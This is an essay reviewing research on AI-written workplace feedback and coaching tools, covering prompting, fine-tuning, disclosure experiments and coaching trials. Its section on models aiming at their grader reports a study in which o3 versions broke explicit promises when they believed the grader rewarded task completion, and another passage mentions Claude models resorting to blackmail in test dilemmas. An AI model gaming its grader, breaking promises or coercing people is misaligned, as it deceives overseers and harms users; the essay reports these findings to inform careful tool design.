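A system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every request, costs much less than training and can still improve feedback. In the GUIDE experiments, a rubric for novelty, significance and soundness raised DeepSeek-R1's precision from 48.0% to 50.3%, most of the way to GUIDE-7B's 51.3%. The gains for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 were similar. But a prompt that asked only about soundness lowered precision for all three models. Asking a model to judge something it judges badly can make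 its feedback worse, so a developer should test each criterion separately.

Prompts seem to improve the form of feedback more easily than its results. With a detailed prompt, GPT-4o earned nearly full marks on the tutoring rubric, but the predicted chance of a correct answer was only 49%, compared with 45% for human tutors. GPT-4o also assigned the rubric scores, and it rated its own replies 2.4 points above the human tutors', while the two student judges put the difference at only 0.7 points.

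Fine-tuning a model on experts' examples can make its feedback worse if the examples are poor. Llama's rubric score fell from 7.20 to 4.73 after training on human tutors' replies, because many tutors had simply told the student to try again. Managers' old appraisal comments would probably be equally poor training material.

It therefore seems better to have experts rewrite a few hundred comments with the written standard in front of them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which describes training Anthropic's Claude models to behave ethically, offers some support for this. One method used conversations in which Claude advises a user on a difficult dilemma. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's written principles. Models trained on the rewritten answers misbehaved in about 1% of test cases, compared with 19% for models trained on the first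 drafts. Advising on dilemmas is a different skill from reviewing a sales call, but the result suggests that a developer should spend money on better examples before buying more.

### When the simulated learner is wrong

Training on predictions works only where the predictions are right. The student model used by Scarlatos and colleagues had an AUROC of only 0.76, and that was on tutoring conversations in which GPT-3.5 played the students.

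Optimisation makes such errors worse because it favours comments that the simulator overrates. Suppose a model writes 16 equally good comments, and the simulator's estimate of each one's benefit has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest-rated comment will look about 18 points better than it is. If the developer trains the model on such comments, part of the apparent progress will come from the simulator's mistakes.

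Scoring each comment with several simulators averages out their random errors but not the errors they share. For example, simulated learners may all read every word of a long comment, while the staff at the asthma clinics mostly left their feedback reports unread. A developer can detect shared errors by regularly giving a sample of the comments to real employees during training and measuring how much their work improves. If the predicted gains keep rising while the real gains level off, further training is probably useless.

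### Models that aim at their grader

A model can learn the wrong lesson even from an accurate grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning teaches models to do what they believe the grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else. They used an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from one training run, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

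The researchers made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. One set claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other claimed the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The table shows the share of cases in which each copy broke the promise.

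| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken promises at a similarly high rate before it saw any documents. Its honesty therefore seems to have depended heavily on what it predicted would earn reward. The pattern grew stronger during training on some tasks but not all, and safety training might reduce it, so the result doesn't show that a commercial feedback tool would behave this way.

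Such a tool could still learn to cite a plausible moment in the call, whether or not anything happened then, if the model grader gives high marks to comments that cite one. More training with the same grader might not help, because the tool gets full reward for correctly predicting which comments the grader will score highly. The developer should have people compare a sample of the comments with the recordings and never use the training grader as the only judge of the finished tool.

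### Training that works only on familiar cases

A tool that has learned not to overpraise sales calls may still overpraise quarterly reports. Writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly. Kutasov and colleagues had found both failures and successes in generalisation seven months earlier.

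Researchers wanted to stop older Claude models from taking harmful actions, such as blackmail, in fictional dilemmas. Training on about 10,000 very similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced the misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the assistant's answers also discussed its values and reasons. But training on near-copies of the test didn't improve the models' results on separate audits, so the better test scores mostly hid the problem.

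The conversations about users' dilemmas looked much less like the test, but they worked as well as a set of near-copies of the test that was 28 times larger. They also improved results on a broader assessment. Kutasov and colleagues think the conversations worked because they taught the reasons for good behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten measurable failures, including sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations and on larger models. These results are encouraging, but the methods were selected from many attempts, so an ordinary first attempt may not generalise as well.

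Training on only one kind of work is likely to leave excess praise in others, because the amount of excess praise already varies so much by subject. A developer should therefore train on several kinds of work and include comments that explain how the evidence supports the rating. The developer should also keep at least one kind of work, such as negotiations, out of the training data and use it to test the tool.

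## Deciding who delivers the feedback, how much of it and with what disclosure

Even an accurate and specific comment may do little good if the employee distrusts its source or receives it along with forty others. Employers therefore have to decide whether software or a person should write the feedback, who should deliver it, how much to give at once and what to tell staff about its source.

The deployment effect is the change in performance caused by who or what produces the feedback. The disclosure effect is the change caused by telling staff that AI produced it. Most trials measure the two together, because a company that gives its staff AI feedback usually also tells them that AI produced it.

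### Separating the comments from the label

*The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) measured the two effects separately at a large financial company in Asia. The 265 participants were new staff on probation, and each made 100 calls a day to a random list of borrowers who were behind on their loans. For a month they received a daily email that quoted mistakes from the previous day's calls and suggested better wording.

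The company randomly chose whether an AI system or an experienced manager wrote each employee's emails. It separately randomized whether the emails named AI or a manager as the source. The managers didn't know which label their comments would carry, so they couldn't put less effort into those labelled as AI. The AI system and the managers each reviewed five calls per employee a day.

| True source | Stated source | Employees | Average collected per day | Change since the month before |
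|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 64 | 11,212 | +19.3% |
| AI | Manager | 69 | 11,882 | +24.2% |
| Manager | AI | 66 | 9,994 | +4.0% |
| Manager | Manager | 66 | 10,489 | +9.5% |

The amounts are in local currency, at about seven units to the US dollar. Employees who got AI comments collected 12.9% more than those who got managers' comments. Employees who thought their comments came from AI collected 5.4% less than those who thought a manager wrote them. The actual source of the comments had about the same effect whichever source employees believed they came from, and vice versa.

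An ordinary trial would have compared only the first and last rows and measured a gain of 6.9%. An employer who disclosed the AI would get that gain, which is only about half of what the comments achieved under a manager's name. Tong and colleagues estimate that the AI label cancelled 43% to 48% of the benefit. After adjustment for each employee's collections the month before, the AI comments added 1,420 a day, and labelling them as AI reduced that gain by 528, or 37%.

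### Why the comments helped and the label hurt

The AI system found about 24 mistakes per email and the managers about 11. It also suggested more corrections for each mistake (1.9 compared with 1.2), so it made roughly 46 suggestions a day, compared with 13 from a manager. Tong and colleagues treat this as higher-quality feedback, although these figures only measure quantity. The extra suggestions were probably sound, because in a pilot test the system misidentified fewer than 1% of mistakes.

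By the fourth week, employees who received AI comments had stopped making about 16 of the mistakes found in their first week, compared with about 6 for those who received managers' comments. This comparison is biased towards the AI, because employees whose reviewer flags more mistakes at the start have more that they can stop making.

In a survey after the experiment, employees who thought AI had written their comments trusted the quality of the feedback less and worried more that AI would replace them. The AI label lowered trust by 0.78 points, but comments that AI had actually written raised it by 4.70 points compared with managers' comments. Employees seem to have recognised better feedback even though they disliked the idea of AI writing it. A statistical analysis linked lower trust and fear of replacement to the drop in performance, but the evidence that they caused it is only suggestive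 because the researchers did not randomly vary either one.

The label seemed to do most harm to the newest staff. The loss was about 766 a day among employees with less than two months at the firm and 826 among those with two to three months. Among those who had been there longer, it was not clearly different from zero. The evidence for this difference is weaker than it sounds, because the estimates for the newer groups had standard errors of 314 and 417. With that much uncertainty, even the average loss of 528 would not have shown up clearly among the longer-serving staff. Nobody in the experiment had been at the firm for more than seven months.

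Tong and colleagues suggest that companies might use AI feedback for veterans and managers' feedback for novices, but this doesn't follow from their figures. If the AI comments helped novices as much as everyone else, adding 1,420 a day, novices would still have gained about 600 after the loss from the AI label. A better reading is that novices should get the AI's analysis from a person, an arrangement other experiments have tested.

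### Limits of the experiment

The experiment lasted one month at one firm and covered calls with a clear goal and an agreed set of good and bad scripts, which negotiation and leadership lack. The "manager" in the emails was an anonymous member of the quality control department, so the experiment doesn't show how people react when their own boss delegates feedback to software.

The system predates today's language models. It transcribed calls, compared the wording with a bank of good examples and retrieved standard corrections. A current model can comment on far more, but it is also more likely to give undeserved praise or report a fault that isn't there. Staff attitudes may have changed too. None of these employees had received AI feedback before, and greater familiarity could reduce their distrust, while more news about AI replacing call-centre staff could increase it.

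The effect's size is another reason for caution. The gain from AI comments equals about one standard deviation of employees' earlier collections (*d* ≈ 1.0), more than twice the average that Kluger and DeNisi found for feedback compared with no feedback. The true source of the comments, together with background characteristics, also accounted for 85% of the variation in how much employees' collections changed. That leaves less room for luck than one would expect, since collections depend partly on which borrowers happen to pay. An independent replication would be very valuable.

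The company misled 135 of the 265 employees, including everyone in the group that collected the most, about who had written their feedback. Employers shouldn't do the same. It is dishonest and may be illegal, and staff who found out would have good reason to distrust any later feedback.

### How much feedback people can use

Roughly 46 suggestions a day is a lot, and some people may have been unable to cope with them, which an average might not show. *Coaching Sales Agents?*, by Luo, Qin and colleagues, describes three randomised experiments at two financial technology companies that looked at this. In the first, either an AI coach or a human coach trained each of 429 sales agents. Middle-ranked agents gained most from having the AI coach instead of the human one, while those at the bottom and the top gained little.

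The weakest agents seemed to get more information than they could absorb, while the strongest seemed the most averse to taking advice from AI. The companies then limited how much feedback the AI coach gave and tried this version with 100 other low-ranked agents, whose sales performance improved substantially. In this account, Luo and colleagues don't report the size of the gains or how many comments were too many.

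This seems to conflict with the results for the debt collectors, who were all new and did better with 46 suggestions than with 13. But new collectors aren't necessarily weak ones, and the emails gave them replacement wording they could use straight away. The weakest collectors may also have gained much less than the average.

*The Implications of Artificial Intelligence Feedback for Worker Productivity* (2024) reports another randomised field experiment, which tested an "AI supervisor" that collected data on sales workers' behaviour and gave them feedback. The AI supervisor raised the productivity of the lowest-ranked workers, who sold more effectively and engaged customers more efficiently. It lowered the productivity of the highest-ranked, mainly because they became less efficient at engaging customers. The result for low-ranked workers is more favourable than in Luo and colleagues' first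 experiment, perhaps because the AI coach there gave more feedback or faced stronger competition from a human coach.

Both experiments suggest that the best performers have little to gain. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, found a similar pattern among 5,172 support agents with a live AI assistant. The assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average, and less experienced agents improved in both speed and quality. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. This is only indirect evidence about feedback, because a live assistant does part of the work. Still, software that compares an expert with a standard script may well mark her down for the departures that make her good.

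An employer can have the software find every mistake but show the agent only some of them. Suppose it flags 24 mistakes in a new agent's calls, and in nine of them she promised a refund by a date she can't guarantee. The feedback can cover that mistake alone and leave the rest for later. None of these experiments identified the right number of corrections to give at once, so the employer has to find it by testing, but one or two would be a sensible start for someone who is struggling.

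### Who should pass it on

In Luo and colleagues' third experiment, 451 low-ranked and high-ranked agents received feedback from an AI coach, from a human coach, or from a manager who passed on the AI coach's feedback. Agents of both ranks performed best with the manager, and the low-ranked agents gained more. The experiment left out middle-ranked agents, so it doesn't show whether they need a manager too.

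A European financial services company has used a similar arrangement for routine training. Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025), in *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, studied 147 of its call-centre agents. Trainers had previously picked three calls per agent to discuss in regular one-to-one sessions. With the software, they received an analysis of every call and decided what to share. Agents had no direct access to the data, but trainers sometimes showed them charts of their progress, which the agents welcomed.

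Average call handling time fell by about 60 seconds, or 9%. Agents talked for roughly half a minute less and kept customers on hold for 23 seconds less. Handling time fell by 17% among newer agents, who mostly got better at subjects they had found difficult, and by 7% among longer-serving agents, who used fewer filler words and hedges such as "maybe". Customer satisfaction seemed to rise slightly, which is some evidence that agents weren't simply rushing customers off the phone.

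The company introduced the software in four of its five teams, two at a time and without randomisation, so any other change in those teams could look like an effect of the software. The most experienced agents didn't take part in the standard training, so the 7% doesn't apply to real experts. But the study shows that software can be useful to agents who never use it themselves.

Managers need time to pass on feedback, and software can free up some of it by reviewing calls. At the Asian lender, each manager reviewed about 110 calls a day for 22 employees. If software did the reviewing, managers could use some of the time saved to talk with each employee for ten minutes a week, which would take under four hours in total.

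AI drafts may also lead people to give feedback they would otherwise skip. In Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues' *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), 11 teaching assistants on a university machine learning course graded work by 88 students and could add comments if they wished. For randomly selected answers, software showed them a draft comment after they had entered the grade. They could edit the draft, send it or ignore it.

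The drafts raised the share of answers that received feedback by 10.8 percentage points. Students found comments written with drafts about as useful as those written without them, and experts generally preferred the ones written with drafts because they were more specific. But the assistants spent about 11 seconds more per answer on feedback, since they wrote more of it and had to check the drafts. They also gave less feedback as the semester went on, with or without drafts. Mahinpei and colleagues measured how much feedback students got and how people rated it, but not whether students' work improved. A firm whose managers rarely comment on anyone's work might get more feedback from them this way, but it shouldn't expect them to save time.

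### When the manager gets in the way

Passing feedback through a manager helps only if the manager is good at it. In *The Performance Effects of Giving Front-Line Employees Direct Access to Performance Data*, Bernstein and Li (2026) tested what happens when employees can see their figures without relying on the manager. At a large US gas utility, sensors in trucks and devices recorded how mechanics spent their time, and only supervisors could see the daily figures. In a field experiment, mechanics at four work centres gained access to their own and their teammates' figures, while those at seven other centres did not.

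Nonproductive time fell by 11% compared with the other centres, but productive time, which earned the company revenue, hardly changed. Mechanics mostly shifted their hours to whatever other activity was convenient. They told an observer that they didn't want to stand out for wasted time, and one said the figures led people to "conform, not excel". The effect was larger among mechanics who had found their supervisors unsupportive, and among those who cared more about external rewards than about the work itself.

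Bernstein and Li's raw time figures came without advice, so they lacked the next step that makes feedback useful. They measured how people used their time, which is closer to performance than a survey answer but is not the same as output. An employer that hands out a dashboard can expect people to avoid whatever looks bad on it. Still, direct access seems a worthwhile safeguard, because an employee with a poor manager can at least see her own results. An employer could give staff their figures and have a manager or trainer help them choose what to work on.

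### How people say they would react

Several recent experiments have measured how people respond to the stated source of feedback, but not how well they work afterwards. In Marót, Palcsó and Szabó's *Source matters, AI anxiety less so* (2026), 192 Hungarian employees imagined receiving an appraisal with praise for their punctuality and a request to communicate more with colleagues. Everyone read the same text, but the researchers gave four accounts of how the supervisor had produced it. Participants answered on seven-point scales.

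| Stated author | Would correct the mistake | Would ask the supervisor for help | Effect on motivation (4 = none) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor alone | 6.02 | 5.31 | 4.79 |
| Supervisor, then polished with AI | 5.56 | 4.82 | 4.68 |
| AI, then reviewed by the supervisor | 5.18 | 4.57 | 4.30 |
| AI alone | 4.43 | 3.43 | 3.66 |

People reacted much worse to feedback from AI alone than to feedback from the supervisor. Their reactions to feedback that the supervisor wrote and then polished with AI did not differ clearly from their reactions to feedback without AI, which is good news for managers who use review-drafting tools this way. Reactions to the two versions that combined supervisor and AI input also did not differ clearly from each other. General anxiety about AI made little difference to these reactions.

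These differences may be larger than they would be at work. Participants knew the situation was imaginary, and the AI label was one of the few things they had to judge by. They were also told that the supervisor sent out the AI text unchanged, so they may have objected to the supervisor's lack of effort rather than to AI. A manager can address that objection by reading and correcting the draft.

Criticism from AI can be easier to accept, at least for some kinds of work. In *A Human-Machine Comparative Study on Employee Motivation for Performance Improvement*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2024) asked 160 Chinese employees to answer a test question. Either a human assessor or an AI assistant then told each of them that they had finished in the bottom fifth, regardless of what they had written. Participants then rated, on a scale of 1 to 7, how much they wanted to improve.

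| Task | Criticism from a person | Criticism from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting sales | 4.60 | 5.71 |
| Resolving a conflict between colleagues | 6.13 | 5.63 |

AI criticism motivated people more than human criticism did on the forecast, but less on the conflict. The ratings for AI are nearly the same in both rows, so most of the difference comes from how people responded to the human assessor. They seem to have resented a person's judgement about a calculation but accepted it about a conflict. A further experiment suggests that people are more motivated when they blame themselves for a poor result, and that the source of the criticism affects whether they do.

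This fits the Hungarian result, because communicating with colleagues is also a matter of judgement. It fits less well with the result for debt collectors, who worked less effectively when told their feedback came from AI, even though their results were easy to count. But the test-takers had no job to lose, and fear of replacement was one likely reason the collectors did worse. Wang and colleagues also measured only what people said about their motivation, and the criticism in their study was a ranking with no advice.

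Reactions may also depend on how fairly people expect a human manager to treat them. Indiana University's Kelley School of Business describes two experiments by Jason Brown, Joseph Burke and Ashley Sauciuc. In one, with 539 observations, participants from underrepresented minorities put in more effort when AI evaluated them than when a manager did. For white men, the school reports the opposite effect in one place and little difference in another. The researchers attribute the pattern to expectations, since participants generally thought AI was less biased.

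That expectation could be wrong, since language models showed gender bias in the hiring tests. This experiment also measured effort outside any real workplace. An employer should check the software's errors for each group before telling minority staff that it will judge them more fairly, because a false promise could do more harm than the manager's reputation did.

### Telling staff about the software without losing the benefit

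An employer can't honestly hide the source, but it can change what the source is. If the software finds the mistakes and a manager checks them, the feedback really does come from both. To the agent who promised refund dates, the manager could say:

> Our software checks all calls. This week it flagged nine where you promised a refund date. I listened to two of them and I agree. On your next refund call, say "within ten working days" instead.

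This message tells her what the software did, shows that someone who knows the job has checked the result, and keeps to one correction. The manager must have listened to the two calls, since otherwise the message is only a friendlier version of the deception at the lender. If the firm has no plans to replace agents with AI, it should say so, because fear of being replaced seems to account for part of the harm. Tong and colleagues recommend explaining the software's purpose and scope, but nobody in their experiment received such an explanation, so an employer should test the wording before relying on it.

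The table below gives starting points for routine, measurable work such as sales and support calls. The first two columns of advice rest mainly on studies that measured performance. The advice on disclosure rests on one such experiment and on people's stated reactions. For work that depends on judgement, such as handling conflicts, a person should probably deliver the feedback at every level. If a new employee already performs well, the amount of feedback she gets should depend on her results, but a person should still deliver it for the first few months.

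| Staff | Who delivers it | How much | What to tell them | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices and low performers | A manager or trainer who has checked the software's findings | One or two corrections at a time, with words to try | Software reviewed the calls and a person chose what to discuss | The best number of corrections |
| Middle performers | The software directly, with a manager available for questions | The most important mistakes, with more detail on request | AI wrote the comments; how to challenge a mistake | Whether a manager would add anything |
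| Experts | A manager or respected colleague, in conversation | Unusual patterns, and anything they ask about | What the software measured and what it can't judge | Whether any routine AI feedback helps them |

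## Choosing a coaching tool for professional and managerial work

An employer can count what a debt collector or sales agent brings in each day, but a manager's work may take months to show results, and people may disagree about its quality. Most trials of coaching tools for such work have therefore asked people how much progress they think they made. The evidence is better for tools that comment on recorded or written work, because researchers can examine the work itself.

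### Human coaches against a chat coach

De Haan, Terblanche and Nowack (2026) made the most direct comparison so far in *A randomised controlled comparison of the effectiveness of human and AI chatbot coaching*. They offered free coaching to managers, nearly all at one multinational education company, and randomly divided 114 volunteers into three groups. During May 2024, one group of 38 met with an accredited coach on Zoom for an hour a week, while a second group of 37 got a chat coach on WhatsApp and were asked to use it for an hour a week. The other 39 waited until June for a human coach. The chat coach followed a script for setting and reviewing goals, and a language model adapted its questions to the conversation.

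Each manager named two goals and later rated how far they had achieved them. These were the results after the first month:

| Outcome | Waiting list | Human coach | Chat coach | Human coach against waiting list, *d* | Chat coach against waiting list, *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on first goal | 50% | 65% | 55% | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Success on second goal | 46% | 65% | 52% | 0.75 | 0.22 |
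| Stress (lower is better) | 25.1 | 22.4 | 25.1 | −0.52 | 0.01 |
| Belief in one's ability to cope | 18.8 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

People who had human coaching did clearly better on all four measures than people who waited. People who used the chat coach did clearly better only on the last measure, and that advantage disappeared when de Haan and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics. The chat group's belief in their ability to cope had hardly risen since the start (*d* = 0.05).

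The trial was too small to rule out a benefit from the chat coach, since it could detect only large effects, of about *d* = 0.70. For the first goal, the 95% confidence interval around the chat coach's 0.20 runs from roughly −0.25 to 0.65, so the true effect could be harmful or as large as the human coaches'. The published analysis compares each kind of coaching only with the waiting list. Based on the group averages, the human coaches' advantage over the chat coach was roughly 0.4 on the first goal and 0.5 on the second, with a margin of error of about 0.45 on each. The human coaches probably did better, but it's hard to say by how much.

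The two kinds of coaching also differed in medium and length, as well as in who did the coaching. One group talked by video for up to four hours in total, while the other typed in chat sessions of about 18 minutes. The average was 4.8 chat sessions, or less than an hour and a half in total. Twelve of the 37 managers never used the chat coach. Leaving out everyone who didn't take part as intended raised its effects to 0.42 and 0.25, which were still not statistically clear. That comparison favours the chat coach, because the managers who kept using it may have been keener.

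An employer should count non-use as part of the result. But these managers had volunteered in the hope of coaching and knew that others were getting a human coach, and four of them asked for one instead. Even so, disappointment may not explain much of the gap. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Barger (2025) in which human coaches spoke to some students through an avatar with a distorted voice. Believing that the coach was an AI made no difference to how effective the coaching was.

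The chat coach is also more than two years old, and current models converse much better, so the result is weak evidence against products on sale now. It is stronger evidence that busy managers may not open a chat coach at all.

### Whose view of progress counts

All the outcomes in the table are self-ratings, and participants knew which coaching they had received. Someone who has enjoyed four free hours with an experienced coach may rate the results generously. Most participants were also remote colleagues of de Haan, who personally followed up with them to get their answers.

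Line managers also rated 81 participants' progress on their goals. Their ratings correlated with the participants' own at only 0.18 for the first goal and 0.29 for the second, so the people who reported the most progress were often not the ones whose managers saw the most. This doesn't show who was right, because a single manager's ratings are unreliable too. But a buyer should be wary of any coaching product whose only evidence is users' reports that they reached their goals.

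De Haan and colleagues did not report whether line managers saw more progress in one group than another. They also left out job performance because they thought three months was too short to measure it. The trial therefore shows that human coaching made managers feel less stressed and more successful, but not that they managed better. Terblanche has a commercial interest in the chat coach, which makes its poor result more credible. De Haan works at a centre for coaching, so he may have an interest in human coaching doing well.

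### Two trials with better results for chat coaches

An earlier comparison seems to contradict this one. In *Comparing artificial intelligence and human coaching goal attainment efficacy* (2022), Terblanche, Molyn and colleagues reported that a chatbot helped people reach their goals as much as human coaches did. They used two trials with students at a British business school, one with human coaches in 2017–18 and one with a fully scripted chatbot in 2019–20. Over ten months, the students repeatedly rated their success on two goals and each goal's difficulty. Each student's score was success multiplied by difficulty, averaged across the two goals.

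At the end, students with the chatbot scored 41.1 and their control group 35.0, a difference of about *d* = 0.37. Students with human coaches scored 41.2 and their control group 37.7, a difference of about *d* = 0.21. But the human coaching had stopped three months earlier, while students could still use the chatbot. When the human coaching ended, its effect was about *d* = 0.53 and the chatbot's was about 0.30.

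Each group in the chatbot trial began with 134 students, but the analysis covers only the 75 with the chatbot and the 73 without it who completed all eight surveys. Students who lost interest in the chatbot and stopped answering are therefore missing from the results, whereas de Haan and colleagues kept their non-users in. Even so, an effect of 0.37 is well within the range that the trial with managers could not rule out, so the two trials disagree much less than their conclusions suggest.

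Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, tested a newer chat coach built on Claude Sonnet. They preregistered the trial by publishing their hypotheses and main analyses before collecting data. They randomly assigned 517 employed adults in Britain and the US to set three goals with the coach, after a written questionnaire on the same topics, or without help. Two weeks later, the 323 who remained rated their progress from 1 to 7.

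| Group | Average progress | Compared with no help, *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Chat coach | 3.45 | 0.33 |
| Written questionnaire | 3.34 | 0.24 (not statistically clear) |
| No help | 3.02 | – |

The chat coach worked better than no help, but its lead over the questionnaire was only 0.08, which could easily be due to chance. The questionnaire may look slightly better than it is, because the app made people spend at least 20 minutes on it and 53 gave up. Those who stayed may have been unusually diligent.

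Right after the session, people were more willing to recommend the chat coach than the questionnaire (*d* = 0.52). This difference was more than six times the difference in progress.

The title attributes the gain to accountability, the feeling of having to answer to someone. People did feel more accountable to the chat coach than to the questionnaire (*d* = 0.43), and those who felt more accountable reported more progress. But Schimpf and colleagues did not vary accountability separately, so people who were already determined might have reported both more accountability and more progress. An employer could still try the idea easily by adding a date to the questionnaire on which a colleague will ask how the goals are going.

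The chat coach also helped people write more specific goals. Schimpf, Maier and colleagues (2026) found that adding feedback made such a chatbot effective, while adaptive suggestions helped less. Buyers should therefore check that a chat coach will question a vague goal such as "communicate better" and not just praise it.

Two smaller studies provide little evidence about work. Ebner, Hofer and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI into career coaching*, found that a career-coaching chatbot reduced negative feelings over three weeks among 82 people, compared with a waiting list. Passmore, Tee and colleagues (2025), in *Human coaches and AI coaching agents*, asked 63 white-collar workers about one session with a human or an AI coach, and the human coach received higher ratings.

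### Feedback on lessons

Tools that examine what a professional did have changed how teachers, counsellors and peer reviewers work. There is much less evidence that pupils, clients or authors benefited.

Dorottya Demszky and colleagues developed software that analyses the transcript of a lesson and shows teachers where they built on something a student said, for example by asking a question about it. *Can Automated Feedback Improve Teachers' Uptake of Student Ideas?* (2023) reports a randomised trial of the software with 1,136 instructors on a free online programming course. The feedback led instructors to build on students' contributions 13% more. The researchers found only suggestive evidence that it also made students more satisfied and helped them complete more assignments.

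Two further trials by Demszky's group had similar results. Among 414 mentors who taught students one to one, feedback increased the habit by 10% and reduced the mentors' talking time by about 5%. Among 523 mathematics and science teachers in Utah, it increased the use of questions that probe students' thinking by 20% but had no clear effect on other teaching practices.

These gains are modest, and they are in habits that software can count. A teacher could ask more probing questions without her students learning more mathematics. But these trials, unlike those of chat coaches, measured what people did in their real work. They also suggest that a tool should focus on one habit, and that employers shouldn't expect the rest of the job to improve with it.

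### Simulated clients with and without feedback

In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025), Louie, Shah and colleagues tested whether rehearsal improves skill. They recruited 94 novice counsellors for a 75-minute session. Each had a ten-minute text chat with a simulated client, practised for 20 minutes with a second, and then had another ten-minute chat with a third. During the practice, a randomly chosen half could also read automated feedback, which pointed out strengths and weaknesses in each message and suggested better wording.

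The table shows, in percentage points, how the novices' messages changed between the first chat and the last. Reflections restate what the client has said.

| Share of messages with | Practice alone | Practice with feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 | +5.4 | 15.0 |
| Good reflections | +1.4 | +3.7 | 2.3 |
| Good questions | +2.4 | +6.6 | 4.1 |
| Poor suggestions (a fall is better) | −5.9 | −5.5 | 0.4 |

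Practice without feedback made empathy worse (*d* = −0.52). Louie and colleagues suggest that the novices were learning from how the simulated clients behaved. The clients responded sceptically to advice, so novices in both groups gave bad advice less often. But the clients responded in much the same way whether or not a message was empathetic, so novices without feedback had no reason to keep trying to show empathy.

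Empathy is also the only skill for which the two groups clearly differed. Reflections and questions improved significantly among novices who got feedback, but not significantly more than among those who didn't, so the trial doesn't establish that feedback caused those gains.

The novices who practised alone did not notice that they were getting worse. They became more confident in their ability to listen and explore a client's problem, going from underrating these skills by about 12 percentile points to overrating them by about 6. Practising on a simulator without feedback can therefore leave people more confident but less skilled.

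The last chat had no feedback, so it measured unaided performance, but only minutes after the practice and with another simulated client. The scoring software was trained partly on the same expert annotations as the feedback model. The novices may therefore have learned to write what both programs recognise as empathy, and nobody tested whether a real client would have felt better understood.

### Feedback to 19,000 peer reviews

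The largest of these experiments involved peer reviewers for the ICLR 2025 conference. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of 44,831 reviews for feedback from Claude Sonnet 3.5. About an hour after posting a selected review, the reviewer received a private comment, which they could ignore. It contained requests for detail where a criticism was vague, references to passages in the paper that might answer a question, or objections to rude remarks.

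The system had safeguards that a workplace tool could also use. One model call removed trivial complaints, and automatic tests blocked comments that only repeated the review or gave no constructive suggestion. The system gave no feedback on 2,692 reviews that were already good enough, or on 829 more for which the generated comments failed the tests. Each review cost about 50 cents to process.

Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The comparison is slightly unfair because the feedback group excludes reviews that needed no improvement, but the difference of 17 percentage points is too large for that to fully explain. Reviewers adopted only about 18% of all the suggestions.

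Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89 times. The sample included only reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions they received, so it doesn't represent all the reviews that received feedback. Length may also have influenced the judges, since the revised reviews were about 80 words longer on average. In Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues' *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, evaluators gave ordinary reviews an average of 3.73 out of 7, but 4.29 when the researchers had padded them with several hundred words of useless text. An extra 80 words of relevant detail should bias judges less.

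This feedback was ultimately meant to help the researchers who had submitted the papers. Their replies to reviewers were 6% longer when the review had been selected for feedback, which suggests that they had more to respond to. The papers' acceptance rate was 32.3%, compared with 30.8% where no review had been selected, but the difference was not statistically clear, and a higher acceptance rate would not have shown that the reviews were better. Thakkar and colleagues did not measure whether researchers improved their papers or whether reviewers wrote a better first draft the next time, when no software commented on it, though both would be better measures.

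Authors' ratings of the reviews they receive are not a reliable measure of review quality. Goldberg and colleagues found that authors gave an average rating of 4.65 to reviews that recommended acceptance and 3.24 to reviews that recommended rejection. This bias toward favorable reviews remained when they compared reviews that other people had rated about equally. Employees may well show the same bias when they rate their appraisals.

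### What the trials in progress can settle

A much larger test of chat coaching is under way. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI, performance, and wellbeing* describes a trial in which 38,000 office employees in 96 countries will get access to a chat coach in random order over 18 months. Those still waiting will serve as a comparison group. Researchers at Oxford will compare pay, promotions and departures, and survey staff about stress and job satisfaction.

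If half the employees had access at a given time, a trial this size could detect an effect of about *d* = 0.03. The trial needs that sensitivity because many employees may not use the coach. If only one in ten do, an effect of 0.3 on users averages out to 0.03 across everyone offered it.

This trial should settle whether offering a chat coach changes people's careers or wellbeing within a year or so. It will provide weaker evidence on how well people do their jobs, because pay and promotion change slowly and depend on managers' decisions. If the number of promotions is fixed, coached employees may get jobs that their colleagues would have had. The trial also has no group with human coaches, and the comparison ends once everyone has access to the chat coach.

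De Vaan, Lobo and Srivastava (2026) have registered a trial, *Human vs. AI Leadership Coaching*, in which a financial services firm is randomly assigning about 200 employees to a certified coach or an AI coach. The outcomes include confidence as a leader, a word-association test of how broadly people think about leadership, and supervisors' ratings of job performance before and after the coaching. The trial is due to end in July 2027.

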